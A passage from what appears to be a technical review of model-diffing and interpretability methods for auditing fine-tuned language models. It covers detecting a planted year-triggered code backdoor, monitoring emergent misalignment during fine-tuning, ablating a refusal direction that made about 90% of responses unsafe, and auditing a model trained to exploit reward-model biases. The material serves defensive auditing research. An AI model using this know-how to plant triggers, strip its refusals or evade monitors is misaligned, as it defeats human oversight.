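The agent did much better with the difference lens, even when it couldn't ask the models anything. The paper's claim of a more than thirtyfold improvement on details is less informative, because that figure comes from dividing 30% by a baseline close to zero. Ordinary questioning worked well on the secret-word models, which openly play their game.

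These results are indirect evidence for shared coordinates. Nothing would make a rotation term (M − I)h̄ resemble cakes or share prices, so the part of the average that training added must be large enough to read despite any rotation. The first token is a demanding test because its activations often have very large norms, and the rotation error grows with the norm. Later positions, up to the 128th, generally carried less information about the topic.

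The signal also persisted when the two models differed much more. For five sets of false facts in two model families, the researchers subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model instead of those of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference then also included all the chat training, but the agent's scores did not change significantly.

### Why the average is so readable

The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, including on text that has nothing to do with them. To test this, they gave the fine-tuned model the base model's value along the average difference and left everything else unchanged:

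new h′ = Ph + (I − P)h′, with P = Δ̄Δ̄ᵀ / ‖Δ̄‖²

Multiplying by P keeps only the component along Δ̄. On the fine-tuning documents, the loss rose in all three models tested, so the models were relying on this direction there. On ordinary text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the direction was making their predictions worse, which fits the overfitting explanation.

In Gemma 3 1B, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, about as much as it did for control directions. Each control direction was the difference between the base model's activations at two random positions in chat text. The researchers think the representations of the two Gemma models had diverged so much that inserting base values along any direction was disruptive. If so, the shared-coordinates assumption held less well here, though a large change in what the model computes could have the same effect.

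Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the signal considerably. The researchers kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. One web sample for every ten documents already made a large difference, and with equal numbers of each, the agent no longer scored above 2 on average. Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, particularly Llama 3.2 1B, where the signal fell to the baseline at the smallest ratio.

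Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. The high scores therefore apply to models trained on very uniform data, and finding no trace doesn't mean fine-tuning changed nothing. A change that occurs only on certain inputs nearly disappears from an average over unrelated text. If a trigger phrase moves the activation by 10 units but appears in one text out of 1,000, it moves the average by only 0.01.

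### Sparse autoencoders trained on differences

A difference SAE looks for such changes by working on individual differences instead of their average. It rebuilds each one as

Δ ≈ Σ fᵢvᵢ + constant

with most of the coefficients fᵢ equal to zero. Each feature vᵢ stands for a kind of change, such as a stronger tendency to refuse, and the constant can absorb a shift common to all inputs.

This method depends more heavily on shared coordinates than a crosscoder, which trains on both models' full activations. If the base activation contains a concept with direction u and strength a, the difference contains a(M − I)u. If fine-tuning rotates the coordinates, the SAE could therefore learn features for ordinary concepts that fine-tuning did not change. A crosscoder can give each of these concepts a separate direction in each model and still treat it as shared. A difference SAE lacks this protection,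 but it doesn't have to use features to represent everything the two models have in common.

That tradeoff seems worthwhile for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Dumas and colleagues took the base activations at layer 13, added each method's estimate of the difference, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A difference SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't come from a large dictionary.

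The crosscoder has a harder task because it estimates the difference by subtracting two reconstructions. If the activations have length 100 and their difference has length 10, an error of length 5 in each reconstruction can add up to an error as large as the difference itself. Neither the 88% nor the crosscoder's figure is evidence of shared coordinates.

The difference SAE explained only 82% of the variance in the differences. Dumas and colleagues take this as a hint that some of what it missed is noise that doesn't affect behaviour. However, adding only the missed part closed 30% of the gap, so it can't all be noise. (The two percentages add up to more than 100 because the later layers are nonlinear.)

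Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, developed a way to find the features that matter for a particular answer. They pick a position where the two models predict very different next tokens. For each feature, they calculate how quickly the KL divergence between the predictions would fall if they added a little of that feature to the base model at layer 13.

In one example, the chat model was replying to an inappropriate request. At one point it wrote "you", where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. Adding the best feature to the base model raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence. Another feature seemed to suppress the phrase "or concerns". A hybrid with the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones ended an offer of help with that phrase in 42% of samples, and in 2% after the researchers added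 the feature. They describe these findings as preliminary.

### A planted backdoor

Kumar tested difference SAEs on SmolLM2-360M fine-tuned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The best difference-SAE feature scored 0.40 for isolating the trigger at layer 18, while the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01 after LoRA training and zero after full fine-tuning.

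The score of 0.40 recurs at nearly every layer tested because of the scoring rule. A feature counts as active on the 5% of samples where it is strongest, or 125 out of 2,500. The trigger appears in 500 samples. If all 125 active samples contain it, precision is 1 and recall is 125/500, or 0.25. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, multiplied by 1 minus the false positive rate. Here the harmonic mean is 0.40 and the false positive rate is zero, so the score is 0.40. This is the highest possible score when 5% of samples count as active, so it can't distinguish a good feature from a perfect one.

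The crosscoder's score of 0.01 is also suspiciously low. A feature that was active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 features should beat 0.01 by chance. Most of the crosscoder's features may have been inactive. The crosscoder also used the older sparsity penalty that Minder and colleagues found to distort crosscoders, and Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK version might narrow the gap. The experiment gives good evidence that a difference SAE can find a conditional change, but weak evidence about how much better it is than a well-trained crosscoder.

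### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, try to combine the two approaches. An ordinary crosscoder favours shared concepts over the rare, small changes that come from narrow fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 20% of its features for shared concepts and 80% for changes, although the shared ones get a larger share of the activations. It still reconstructs both models, but its loss has an additional term:

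‖Δ − Σ fᵢ(d′ᵢ − dᵢ)‖²

The sum covers only the features reserved for changes, where dᵢ and d′ᵢ are feature i's directions in the base and fine-tuned models. Shared features therefore can't help explain the difference, even if their directions differ between the models. This brings back some of the difference SAE's weakness, because a rotation would force the reserved features to account for ordinary concepts.

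The models themselves generate part of the training text. The base model answers 100,000 prompts, the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000, and both models then process all the prompts and answers. Both models therefore see the same token sequences, which include text where fine-tuning is likely to matter.

The test used ten narrowly fine-tuned models of the same four kinds as the difference lens study. For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three reserved features whose directions were largest in the fine-tuned model relative to the base, then checked them by steering and reading the texts that activated them most. They found a relevant feature in each of the ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

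Some of these features also worked in the base model. When asked whether bakers generally preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake, the base model correctly answered no, but it answered yes when the researchers added the cake feature. Adding another feature made the base model give misaligned answers. This suggests that these directions can affect the outputs of both models, even though they do so by default only in the fine-tuned one. The cat-loving model was harder to analyse. Adding its feature to the base model produced expressions of fondness for animals in general, rather than for cats in particular.

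To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a scale where 0.5 means equally large in both models, every reserved feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because the activations of identical models differ by exactly zero. A rotated copy would be a better test, since it behaves identically but its activations differ greatly from the original's.

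Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens at revealing false facts and emergent misalignment. Both got perfect scores on the secret-word game, and the lens did better on subliminal learning. Delta-Crosscoder did this without an agent that could question the models, but it needs about 200 million tokens of training, and its training data included the fine-tuning data where available. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving those data out didn't change the results qualitatively. For a model fine-tuned on very uniform data, it makes sense to try the lens first because it takes less compute.

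### Projecting the difference onto a known direction

When researchers already know what they are looking for, they can measure how far the average activation has moved along one direction. For a direction d of length one, the projection is

d·Δ̄ = d·(M − I)h̄ + d·c + d·ē

Only the part of the rotation error that lies along d affects the projection onto d. At width 4,096, a randomly oriented vector typically has a component along d of about 1/64 of its length. A 10-degree rotation would move the average activation by about 17% of its length. If that movement were in a random direction, the projection would change by roughly 0.3% of the activation's length, but a rotation towards d would change it far more.

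Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind. Each is found by contrasting the activations of a model that displays a trait, such as malice, with those of a model that doesn't. Movement along the direction during fine-tuning is a warning sign that the trait may be growing.

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) use seven such directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. To find each direction, they run the base model on 30 questions, combined with five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it, and subtract the average activation under the discouraging prompts from the average under the encouraging ones. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they run 115 neutral prompts and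 project the change in the average activation onto the seven directions. A regression model fitted on earlier fine-tunes of the same base model then predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven projections.

They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from datasets that played no part in the fitting. The table compares several inputs to the regression, each with the best or preselected version of the method:

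| Input | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait projections | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Length of the average difference | 0.959 | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Projection onto one "evil" persona vector | 0.939 | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| SAE coefficients of the average difference | 0.873 | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 0.763 | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The predictions also matched a separate safety score based on 140 prompts, with an R² of 0.827. But the 468 checkpoints come from only 36 training runs, so they provide far fewer than 468 independent tests.

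The regression learns from labelled fine-tunes, so it could in principle use any consistent movement, including a rotation, even if the trait directions had lost their meaning. A comparison with other directions counts against this explanation. The monitor missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints with seven random directions and 36.9% with seven style directions, such as humour and formality.

Harmless training can also cause a large movement along the trait directions. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, the harmless training moved the projections 72% as far as the dangerous training did. Yet across all four models tested, at most 0.46% of answers were misaligned after harmless training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training. The pattern across the seven traits distinguished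 the two kinds of training much better than the total distance did.

The monitor mostly detects misalignment as it appears. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it first raised an alarm at the same checkpoint where the run crossed the 6% threshold. The alarm came earlier in four runs and later in the other four. The monitor needs recalibrating when the training method changes. Monitors fitted on LoRA runs ranked checkpoints from full fine-tuning well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones at the old alarm threshold.

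### Causes, effects and readers

A difference at layer 20 includes everything that any layer up to that point wrote differently, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning changed layer 20 itself. A change from layer 3 may still be there. Kumar suggests this as a reason the backdoor was about equally easy to find at every layer tested.

Subtracting the difference between the fine-tuned and base activations at layer 19 from the same difference at layer 20 gives the change in what layer 20 adds to the residual stream. This change combines the effect of layer 20's changed weights with its response to a changed input. Running the fine-tuned layer 20 on the base model's input to that layer separates the two effects, provided the two models share coordinates at that point.

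The size of a difference is also a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, since later layers may respond weakly to a large difference and strongly to a small one. Interventions can test this effect. Adding a direction to the activations shows what behaviour it can cause, and replacing the component along that direction with the base model's value shows whether the fine-tuned model relies on it. But adding a large multiple of the direction can produce behaviour that the original difference was too small to cause.

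Finally, a reader designed for whole activations may not work on a difference. A linear probe is the easiest case, because

(w·h′ + b) − (w·h + b) = w·Δ

Subtracting a linear probe's base score from its fine-tuned score cancels the constant b, so applying the probe to the difference in activations without b gives exactly the change in score. The logit lens, by contrast, normalises its input, so multiplying a difference by 100 barely changes the tokens it lists or their probabilities. A negligible difference can therefore give its top tokens probabilities as high as a large difference would.

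An SAE trained on whole activations has thresholds suited to them. Suppose a feature becomes active when its input exceeds 5, and its coefficient is the excess. If fine-tuning raises the input from 6 to 8, the coefficient rises from 1 to 3. But if the SAE is given only the difference, the input is 2, which is below the threshold, so the coefficient is 0. The SAE can also miss a feature that fine-tuning weakened, because coefficients can't be negative.

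This may be one reason SAE coefficients did so poorly in Nghiem and colleagues' comparison. The researchers fed average differences into SAEs trained on the base models' activations. Those SAEs were also small, with 256 features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Encoding the two activations separately and then subtracting the coefficients avoids the problem in the example, but it exaggerates changes near a threshold.

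## Reusing lenses, sparse autoencoders and activation verbalizers

Researchers often apply the base model's reader unchanged to a fine-tuned model to avoid training a new one. How well this works depends on which directions the reader uses and how much error it tolerates.

### The tuned lens

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of reusing a lens. The tuned lens has an affine map for each layer, called a translator, which is initialized to the identity before training.

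Reusing a translator requires the two models to agree at two layers. If A and b are the base translator's matrix and constant, h′ is the fine-tuned model's activation and u′ is a column of its unembedding, the token's score is

u′·Norm(Ah′ + b)

Here A takes input in the base model's coordinates at the chosen layer and produces output in the base model's final-layer coordinates, to which u′ is then applied. The lens therefore requires the fine-tuned model to share the base model's coordinates at both layers. If fine-tuning had rotated the stream by Q, the correct translator would be QAQᵀ with the constant Qb. The J-lens has the same two requirements because its matrix also maps from a middle layer to the last one. Using the base model's unembedding would remove the final-layer requirement, but the lens would then miss any change to the unembedding itself.

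Belrose and colleagues trained translators on LLaMA 13B and applied them to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, using Vicuna's own unembedding. They compared this reused lens with one trained directly on Vicuna. On text like LLaMA's pretraining data, the reused lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's final predictions was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. On a dataset of conversations, they found no significant difference. The reused lens did much better than the logit lens.

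If a token averages four bytes, 0.3 bits per byte is about 1.2 bits per token, so the worst case is not negligible. The result on conversations may also slightly overstate how well the lens transfers, because neither lens was trained on conversations. Translators can also work despite some mismatch. In Pythia 12B, a translator trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss, even though their activations differ. The test is good evidence that LLaMA and Vicuna have similar coordinates, but it could have missed a fairly small rotation.

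### Rebuilding a chat model's activations with a base SAE

When researchers reuse a base model's SAE on a fine-tuned model, the encoder has to detect each feature in the fine-tuned activation, using thresholds that suit the activation's length. The decoder then has to rebuild the activation from the base model's feature directions.

In 2024, researchers trained one SAE on Mistral-7B and another on its chat version, Mistral-7B-Instruct, then tried each on both models. Both SAEs read layer 16 and trained on the same kind of pretraining text. To test an SAE, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and let the remaining layers finish the prediction. The percentage of loss recovered is

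(loss with zeros − loss with the SAE) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where "loss with zeros" comes from replacing the activations with zeros. On pretraining text, the results were:

| SAE trained on | Applied to | Active features per token | Normal loss | Loss with SAE | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 1.51 | 1.63 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
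| Chat | Chat | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% |

The base SAE recovers almost as much loss on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE does, but it explains clearly less variance.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scale. With zeros, the loss is 10.37 nats, about the same as guessing uniformly among Mistral's 32,000 tokens. Against such a poor baseline, almost any reasonable reconstruction scores above 95%. Comparing what each SAE fails to capture is fairer. The base SAE leaves 1.15% of the loss unrecovered, 16% more than the other SAE's 0.99%, and 39.1% of the variance unexplained, 27% more than the other's 30.8%.

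Explained variance weights errors in all directions equally, whereas the loss rises only if later layers turn an error into a worse prediction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and later layers use only the second. An SAE that loses only the first coordinate explains just 10% of the variance but leaves the predictions unchanged, while one that loses only the second explains 90% but removes everything the later layers use.

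An SAE can score high on loss recovered and still raise the model's loss substantially. On answers that Mistral-7B-Instruct had written itself, the normal loss was 0.16 nats. The base SAE raised it to 0.49 and the chat SAE to 0.46, roughly tripling it, yet both recovered more than 97% of the loss. In Qwen1.5 0.5B, the base SAE recovered more of the chat model's loss than the chat SAE did (97.6% against 95.8%) but explained much less of the variance (59.2% against 76.1%). Explained variance is usually more relevant for reading features, because a feature can matter to an auditor without affecting the next token.

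### Outliers, a failure and a cheap repair

The results above exclude activations with unusually large norms, which made up about 0.2% of the total in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Most were at the start token or at newlines. Including them raised the base SAE's mean squared error on the chat model from 1,327 to 724,350 and lowered its explained variance to 32.2%. In the Qwen model, explained variance fell to −160%, so the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average.

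A few activations can do this because, for the same relative error, squared error grows with the square of an activation's length. An activation 50 times as long as usual therefore has 2,500 times the squared error. Excluding these activations is reasonable when testing how well an SAE handles ordinary text. But auditors may want to read the positions where they occur, and a bad reconstruction at the start token can also disrupt later positions that attend to it.

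SAE transfer between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B failed even without the outliers. On the chat model, the base SAE had 219 active features per token, compared with 60 for the chat model's own SAE. It raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12 nats, recovering only 25%, and its squared error was 16 times the variance of the activations. Applying the chat SAE to the base model was worse, with nearly 7,000 active features per token and a loss of 98 nats.

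The weights of Gemma v1 2B changed unusually much between the base and chat versions, compared with other fine-tuned models. This is a plausible reason for the SAE's failure, but it doesn't show what kind of change was responsible. The residual stream could have rotated, or the model could have started computing very different things in much the same coordinates. Fitting a rotation and an affine map to paired activations would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

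Later in 2024, other researchers tried base SAEs on a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics and a version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned for Python. The average cosine between base and fine-tuned activations was 0.965 for Mistral and 0.669 for Gemma. The Mistral SAE kept working reasonably well, while the Gemma SAE degraded badly, although some of its features still seemed to transfer. The Python model was trained from Gemma's instruction-tuned version, so the damage may have happened before the Python fine-tuning. Still, a low cosine is a sign that an SAE may not transfer, and it takes little compute to measure.

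For Mistral, a little more training restored most of the base SAE's performance on the chat model. The researchers continued training it on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, compared with the 800 million used to train an SAE from scratch. With the outliers included, it then explained 65.4% of the variance, close to the 69.4% for the chat model's own SAE, and used fewer active features. The researchers didn't try this on Gemma, which would have been a much harder test, or check whether the retrained features were as easy to interpret.

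### Old features in new contexts

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested base SAEs more broadly, on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. Every SAE had 65,536 features, with exactly 100 active at each token.

Galichin and colleagues separated the effect of the model from the effect of the text. Moving from pretraining text to conversations, while still reading the base model, added about 5 percentage points to the unexplained variance. Moving from the base model to the chat model on the same conversations added only 2 or 3 more. Most of the loss therefore came from the text, though it could easily have been attributed to fine-tuning if both had changed at once. For the Qwen models, neither change made much difference. They suggest this is because Qwen's pretraining data already included many conversations.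 Transfer also worked well for Gemma 2 2B, so the earlier failure doesn't apply to every Gemma model.

An SAE can reconstruct both models' activations well while using different features for each. Galichin and colleagues ran both models on identical pretraining text and selected the tokens where the cosine between their activations was below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. At each of these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one. The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per model, the two models shared between 18 and 67.

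They call this feature drift. In their account, fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active instead of creating new ones. The reconstruction results fit this account, because a dictionary that lacked the chat model's concepts should have reconstructed that model's activations less accurately.

The overlap figures probably overstate how much a typical token changes, since they cover only tokens selected for having changed a lot. The SAE also exaggerates the change because it keeps only the 100 strongest features, so a feature can drop out when another overtakes it, even if its own input hasn't changed. As with Chopra's SAE comparison, random changes of the same size would be a useful baseline.

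Galichin and colleagues offer a second test, in which the SAE's reconstruction error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations. They take this as evidence that the SAE captures something specific to the chat model. But the test is easy to pass. When the cosine between the two activations is below 0.9, the squared distance is at least 19% of the chat activation's squared length, so any SAE with a smaller error than that would pass.

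Their case study of refusal is more convincing. In Gemma 2 2B, they found the features more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. The two lists of 64 features had only five in common. They then combined the feature directions from each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

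| Features chosen from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe responses after removing the combined direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activity | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model's activity | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Before the intervention, nearly all the chat model's responses to harmful requests were safe. Removing the direction built from the chat model's active features made about 90% of them unsafe, as many as removing the true refusal direction did. So the base SAE already had features that could control refusal, but examining how the base model processed harmful instructions would not have revealed them.

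One weakness is that the prompts were not identical. The chat model's activation came from the end of its chat template, while the base model's came from a plain newline after the instruction, so some of the difference between the lists may come from the template. The interventions don't have this problem, since they were all done in the chat model.

### Why a feature's label can go out of date

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a feature's old label still applies. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and those texts can change even if the feature's direction is still useful for reconstructing activations.

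Suppose a base model has a feature with direction d that is active on letters of apology, so a researcher labels it "apology". After safety training, the chat model might also add 2d to the stream when it reads a request for instructions to build a weapon. The SAE gives the feature a coefficient of 2 and rebuilds the activation perfectly. A monitor that relies on the label would report an apology in a text that contains none.

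The label might still be partly right, since the model could be preparing to apologise for refusing. A researcher could check this without training a new SAE by collecting new texts that activate the feature in the fine-tuned model, then adding the feature's direction to that model's residual stream and observing the effect.

Tools that label a feature from its direction alone wouldn't detect that fine-tuning has changed when the feature is active, because their input stays the same if the direction does. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes one such tool, a language model that takes the feature's decoder vector as input. It works on different SAEs within one model's coordinates without further training, but features from another model need an adapter.

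### Using a base SAE to look for change

Feature drift makes old labels less reliable, but it also makes a base SAE useful for comparing models. A researcher can run both models on the same text, encode each model's activations separately with the SAE, and rank the features by how much their average coefficients changed. The labels are still valid for the base model at least, so they offer a first guess about what has changed.

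Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used features this way in 2025 to study emergent misalignment. According to Galichin and colleagues, the OpenAI team found "misaligned persona" features that were present before fine-tuning and became more active after training on harmful data. If so, the fine-tuned model could use a malicious character it had already learned during pretraining, rather than learn one from a few thousand narrow examples. Ward and colleagues' work on backtracking also suggests that fine-tuning can reuse what the base model has learned.

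Ranking features by their change in activity can only find changes that the base SAE's features can express. A new concept might appear as small changes in many old features, or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. An SAE's features also depend on its training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used only generic text to train an SAE on the activations of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. That model had learned to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of a reward model's bias. It was trained on the misaligned model itself, so the missing feature wasn't caused by reusing a base model's SAE.

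Researchers can also let the SAE follow the model. Stage-wise model diffing, a method from Anthropic, continues training the base SAE on the fine-tuned model's activations and measures how far each feature's decoder vector turns. Feature 500 starts from the same vector in both SAEs, so there's no need to search for its counterpart. The difficulty is that new training text can turn a feature even if the model hasn't changed. The method therefore reaches the final SAE by two routes:

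1. Train the base SAE on the new text with the old model, then switch to the new model.
2. Train it on the old text with the new model, then switch to the new text.

A feature that changes in the last step of both routes depends on the new model and the new text together. A backdoor should produce this pattern, because it requires both an altered model and an input that contains the trigger.

This method would make a rotation of the whole stream easy to notice, because nearly every feature would turn. But, as with crosscoders, identical starting weights could make the cosines underestimate the change if the extra training is short.

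### Activation oracles on fine-tuned models

In *Activation Oracles*, each question to the oracle includes a placeholder token for every activation it is about. After the oracle's second layer, the activation v is added to the placeholder's own vector p, at the same length:

new p = p + ‖p‖ v/‖v‖

This removes any difference in length between the base and fine-tuned activations. Differences in direction still matter, because the oracle's training examples, about a million in total, all used the original model's activations.

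The researchers then applied the oracles unchanged to fine-tuned versions of the same models:

| Fine-tuned model | What the oracle had to report | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that hint at a secret word | The word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Llama 3.3 70B following encoded instructions in its prompt | The instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
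| Three open models trained on invented biographies | A fact about a person, given only the name | About 14% | About 5% for an oracle with no training |

A version for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35% on the biographies. These results show that an oracle can obtain information from a fine-tuned model that is in neither the prompt nor the oracle's own training data. They don't show how much accuracy the oracle loses by reading a fine-tuned model, because the paper doesn't compare it with an oracle trained on that model's activations. This comparison would not have taken much compute for the smaller models, since training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 GPU-hours.

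Without it, a low score is hard to interpret. The biography models answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but scored close to chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. Their activations may not have contained the facts in a form that any method could read. On a related dataset, even linear probes fitted to extract the facts reached only 25%.

The oracles could also read activation differences, although they had not been trained on any. The researchers replaced the Activation Difference Lens with an oracle in the GPT-5-style auditing setup described earlier, and audited models trained on harmful advice mixed with ordinary conversations. Both methods averaged about 2 out of 5, which means the agent generally identified the topic of the advice. The oracle needed only one fixed question, while the lens needed about 100 trial responses to choose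 a steering strength.

An agent can sometimes get such answers right by guessing, especially if many of the possible behaviours are similar. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) controls for this in its tests of oracles on activation differences. It uses the scoring criteria for one family of trained behaviours to grade the agent's answers about models from other families. These scores estimate how well an answer does when it is unrelated to the behaviour being graded.

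### Natural language autoencoders on fine-tuned models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but they give no numbers and say they did not study this carefully. They usually start training the autoencoders from an early fine-tuned version of Claude, and say the autoencoders also appear to work on the pretrained model and on other versions.

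Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this more directly with the autoencoders released for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They passed each fine-tuned activation through the verbalizer, turned the description back into an activation with the reconstructor, and measured the variance explained. Reconstruction remained good on lightly fine-tuned models and became noticeably worse only for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B.

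This test depends on shared coordinates twice. The verbalizer has to read the fine-tuned activation along the original model's directions, and the reconstructor then produces a vector in the original model's coordinates. If fine-tuning had rotated the residual stream, the score would fall even if the verbalizer still produced a perfect description.

To help explain the scores, Blasi Núñez and colleagues also measure how far fine-tuning moved the activations. After rescaling to a fixed length, their measure works out as

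shift = 2(1 − s) / (1 − r)

where s is the cosine between the two models' activations on the same prompt and r is the average cosine between the original model's activations on different neutral prompts. If s is 0.99 and r is 0.9, the shift is 0.2. This builds in the baseline that a raw cosine lacks. They describe a shift above 1 as larger than the typical difference between neutral prompts. By the same formula, though, two unrelated neutral prompts would have an average shift of 2. A value of 1 is the typical squared distance from a neutral activation to the average one.

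As with SAEs, good reconstruction is limited evidence for verbalizers, because a wrong description can still reconstruct the activation well. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced specific claims in the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder's descriptions with false alternatives, one at a time. The original descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a claim made a clear difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected the score, while masking its content words ruined it, so the score depends mostly on the general topic.

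The 2% is a lower bound. When Dingeto tried the test on a topic that the activation was known to contain, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher for a good reconstruction score to support any particular claim. A high score on a fine-tuned model therefore suggests that the autoencoder still captures the general content of the model's activations.

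Secret words give a better test because the right answer is known. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* covers 12 models, made by training each of four original models three times, to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". The unchanged verbalizers named the right word at 14% to 27% of token positions. At positions where the three versions of a model had processed identical text, the verbalizers named the right word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time.

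All three versions were given the same text, so a verbalizer that merely guessed at that text would produce the same output for each. This rules out the usual objection that guessing is all a verbalizer does. The rates also look more useful over a whole transcript. In 100 positions, an auditor would see the right word perhaps 12 to 25 times and a wrong one at most three times. But again there is no comparison with a verbalizer trained on the fine-tuned models, so we still don't know how much accuracy is lost by reusing the base model's verbalizer.

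Blasi Núñez and colleagues also gave verbalizers the difference between the two models' activations. To check whether this could work, they first did arithmetic on word activations within one model, such as subtracting the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman". At the position of the word itself, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected answer, and they almost never named the subtracted word.

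This is encouraging, but the difference between two models' activations is a harder input. The word test adds two activations and subtracts one, which leaves one copy of whatever all activations have in common, as in a normal activation. Subtracting one model's activation from the other's removes that shared part. Even so, the verbalizers recovered the secret word from the difference for most of the models trained to conceal one. Further training on differences improved the results on models not used in that training. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so an auditor could find the word without having the model write anything. For models trained on harmful advice, the verbalizers did better than questioning the model but not as well as the best existing comparison methods.

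To audit the misaligned version of Haiku 3.5, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a new autoencoder, starting from the misaligned model's weights, instead of reusing an existing one. With it, an auditing agent could discover that the model was exploiting known biases, even without access to the training data. Some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about those biases. A verbalizer made from the original Haiku 3.5 could describe a common concept like the moon, but it wouldn't have learned about that study. Even if the two models shared coordinates exactly, it might describe the activation in more general terms or miss the idea altogether. Training a new autoencoder avoids this problem but takes considerable compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours.

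## Reusing linear probes after a model update

A linear probe reads a single direction of the residual stream, so it can keep working after changes that would make a subtraction or an SAE unusable. Developers use probes to detect harmful requests or personal data while a model runs, and would like to keep the same probe when they update the model. The evidence that this works is mixed. Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests kept almost all their accuracy on heavily retrained models, while Duan found that small adapters caused a serious loss in more than 40% of tests.

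### What drift does to a score

A probe raises an alarm if its score w·h + b exceeds a threshold. (Many probes first standardise each coordinate using the base model's averages and spreads, but one can fold those steps into w and b.) On a fine-tuned model with h′ = Mh + c, again leaving out the error, the score becomes

w·(Mh + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h + w·c + b

Using the old probe on the new model is therefore equivalent to using a probe on the base model with weights Mᵀw instead of w and w·c added to the constant.

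The offset w·c can move scores across the threshold but can't change their ranking. The matrix M changes the direction that the probe effectively reads. If Mᵀw is a positive multiple of w, M only rescales the scores and their ranking stays the same. Otherwise the score depends on parts of the activation that didn't affect it before, and the ranking may change.

Suppose a model of width two represents harmfulness in its first coordinate and formality in its second. The probe has weights w = (1, 0) and bias b = −2, and it raises an alarm when the score w·h + b is above zero. A harmless formal letter with h = (1, 6) scores −1, and a harmful casual message with h = (3, 0) scores 1.

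- If fine-tuning adds c = (1.5, 0), the scores become 0.5 and 2.5. Both inputs now raise an alarm, but moving the threshold to 1.5 solves the problem.
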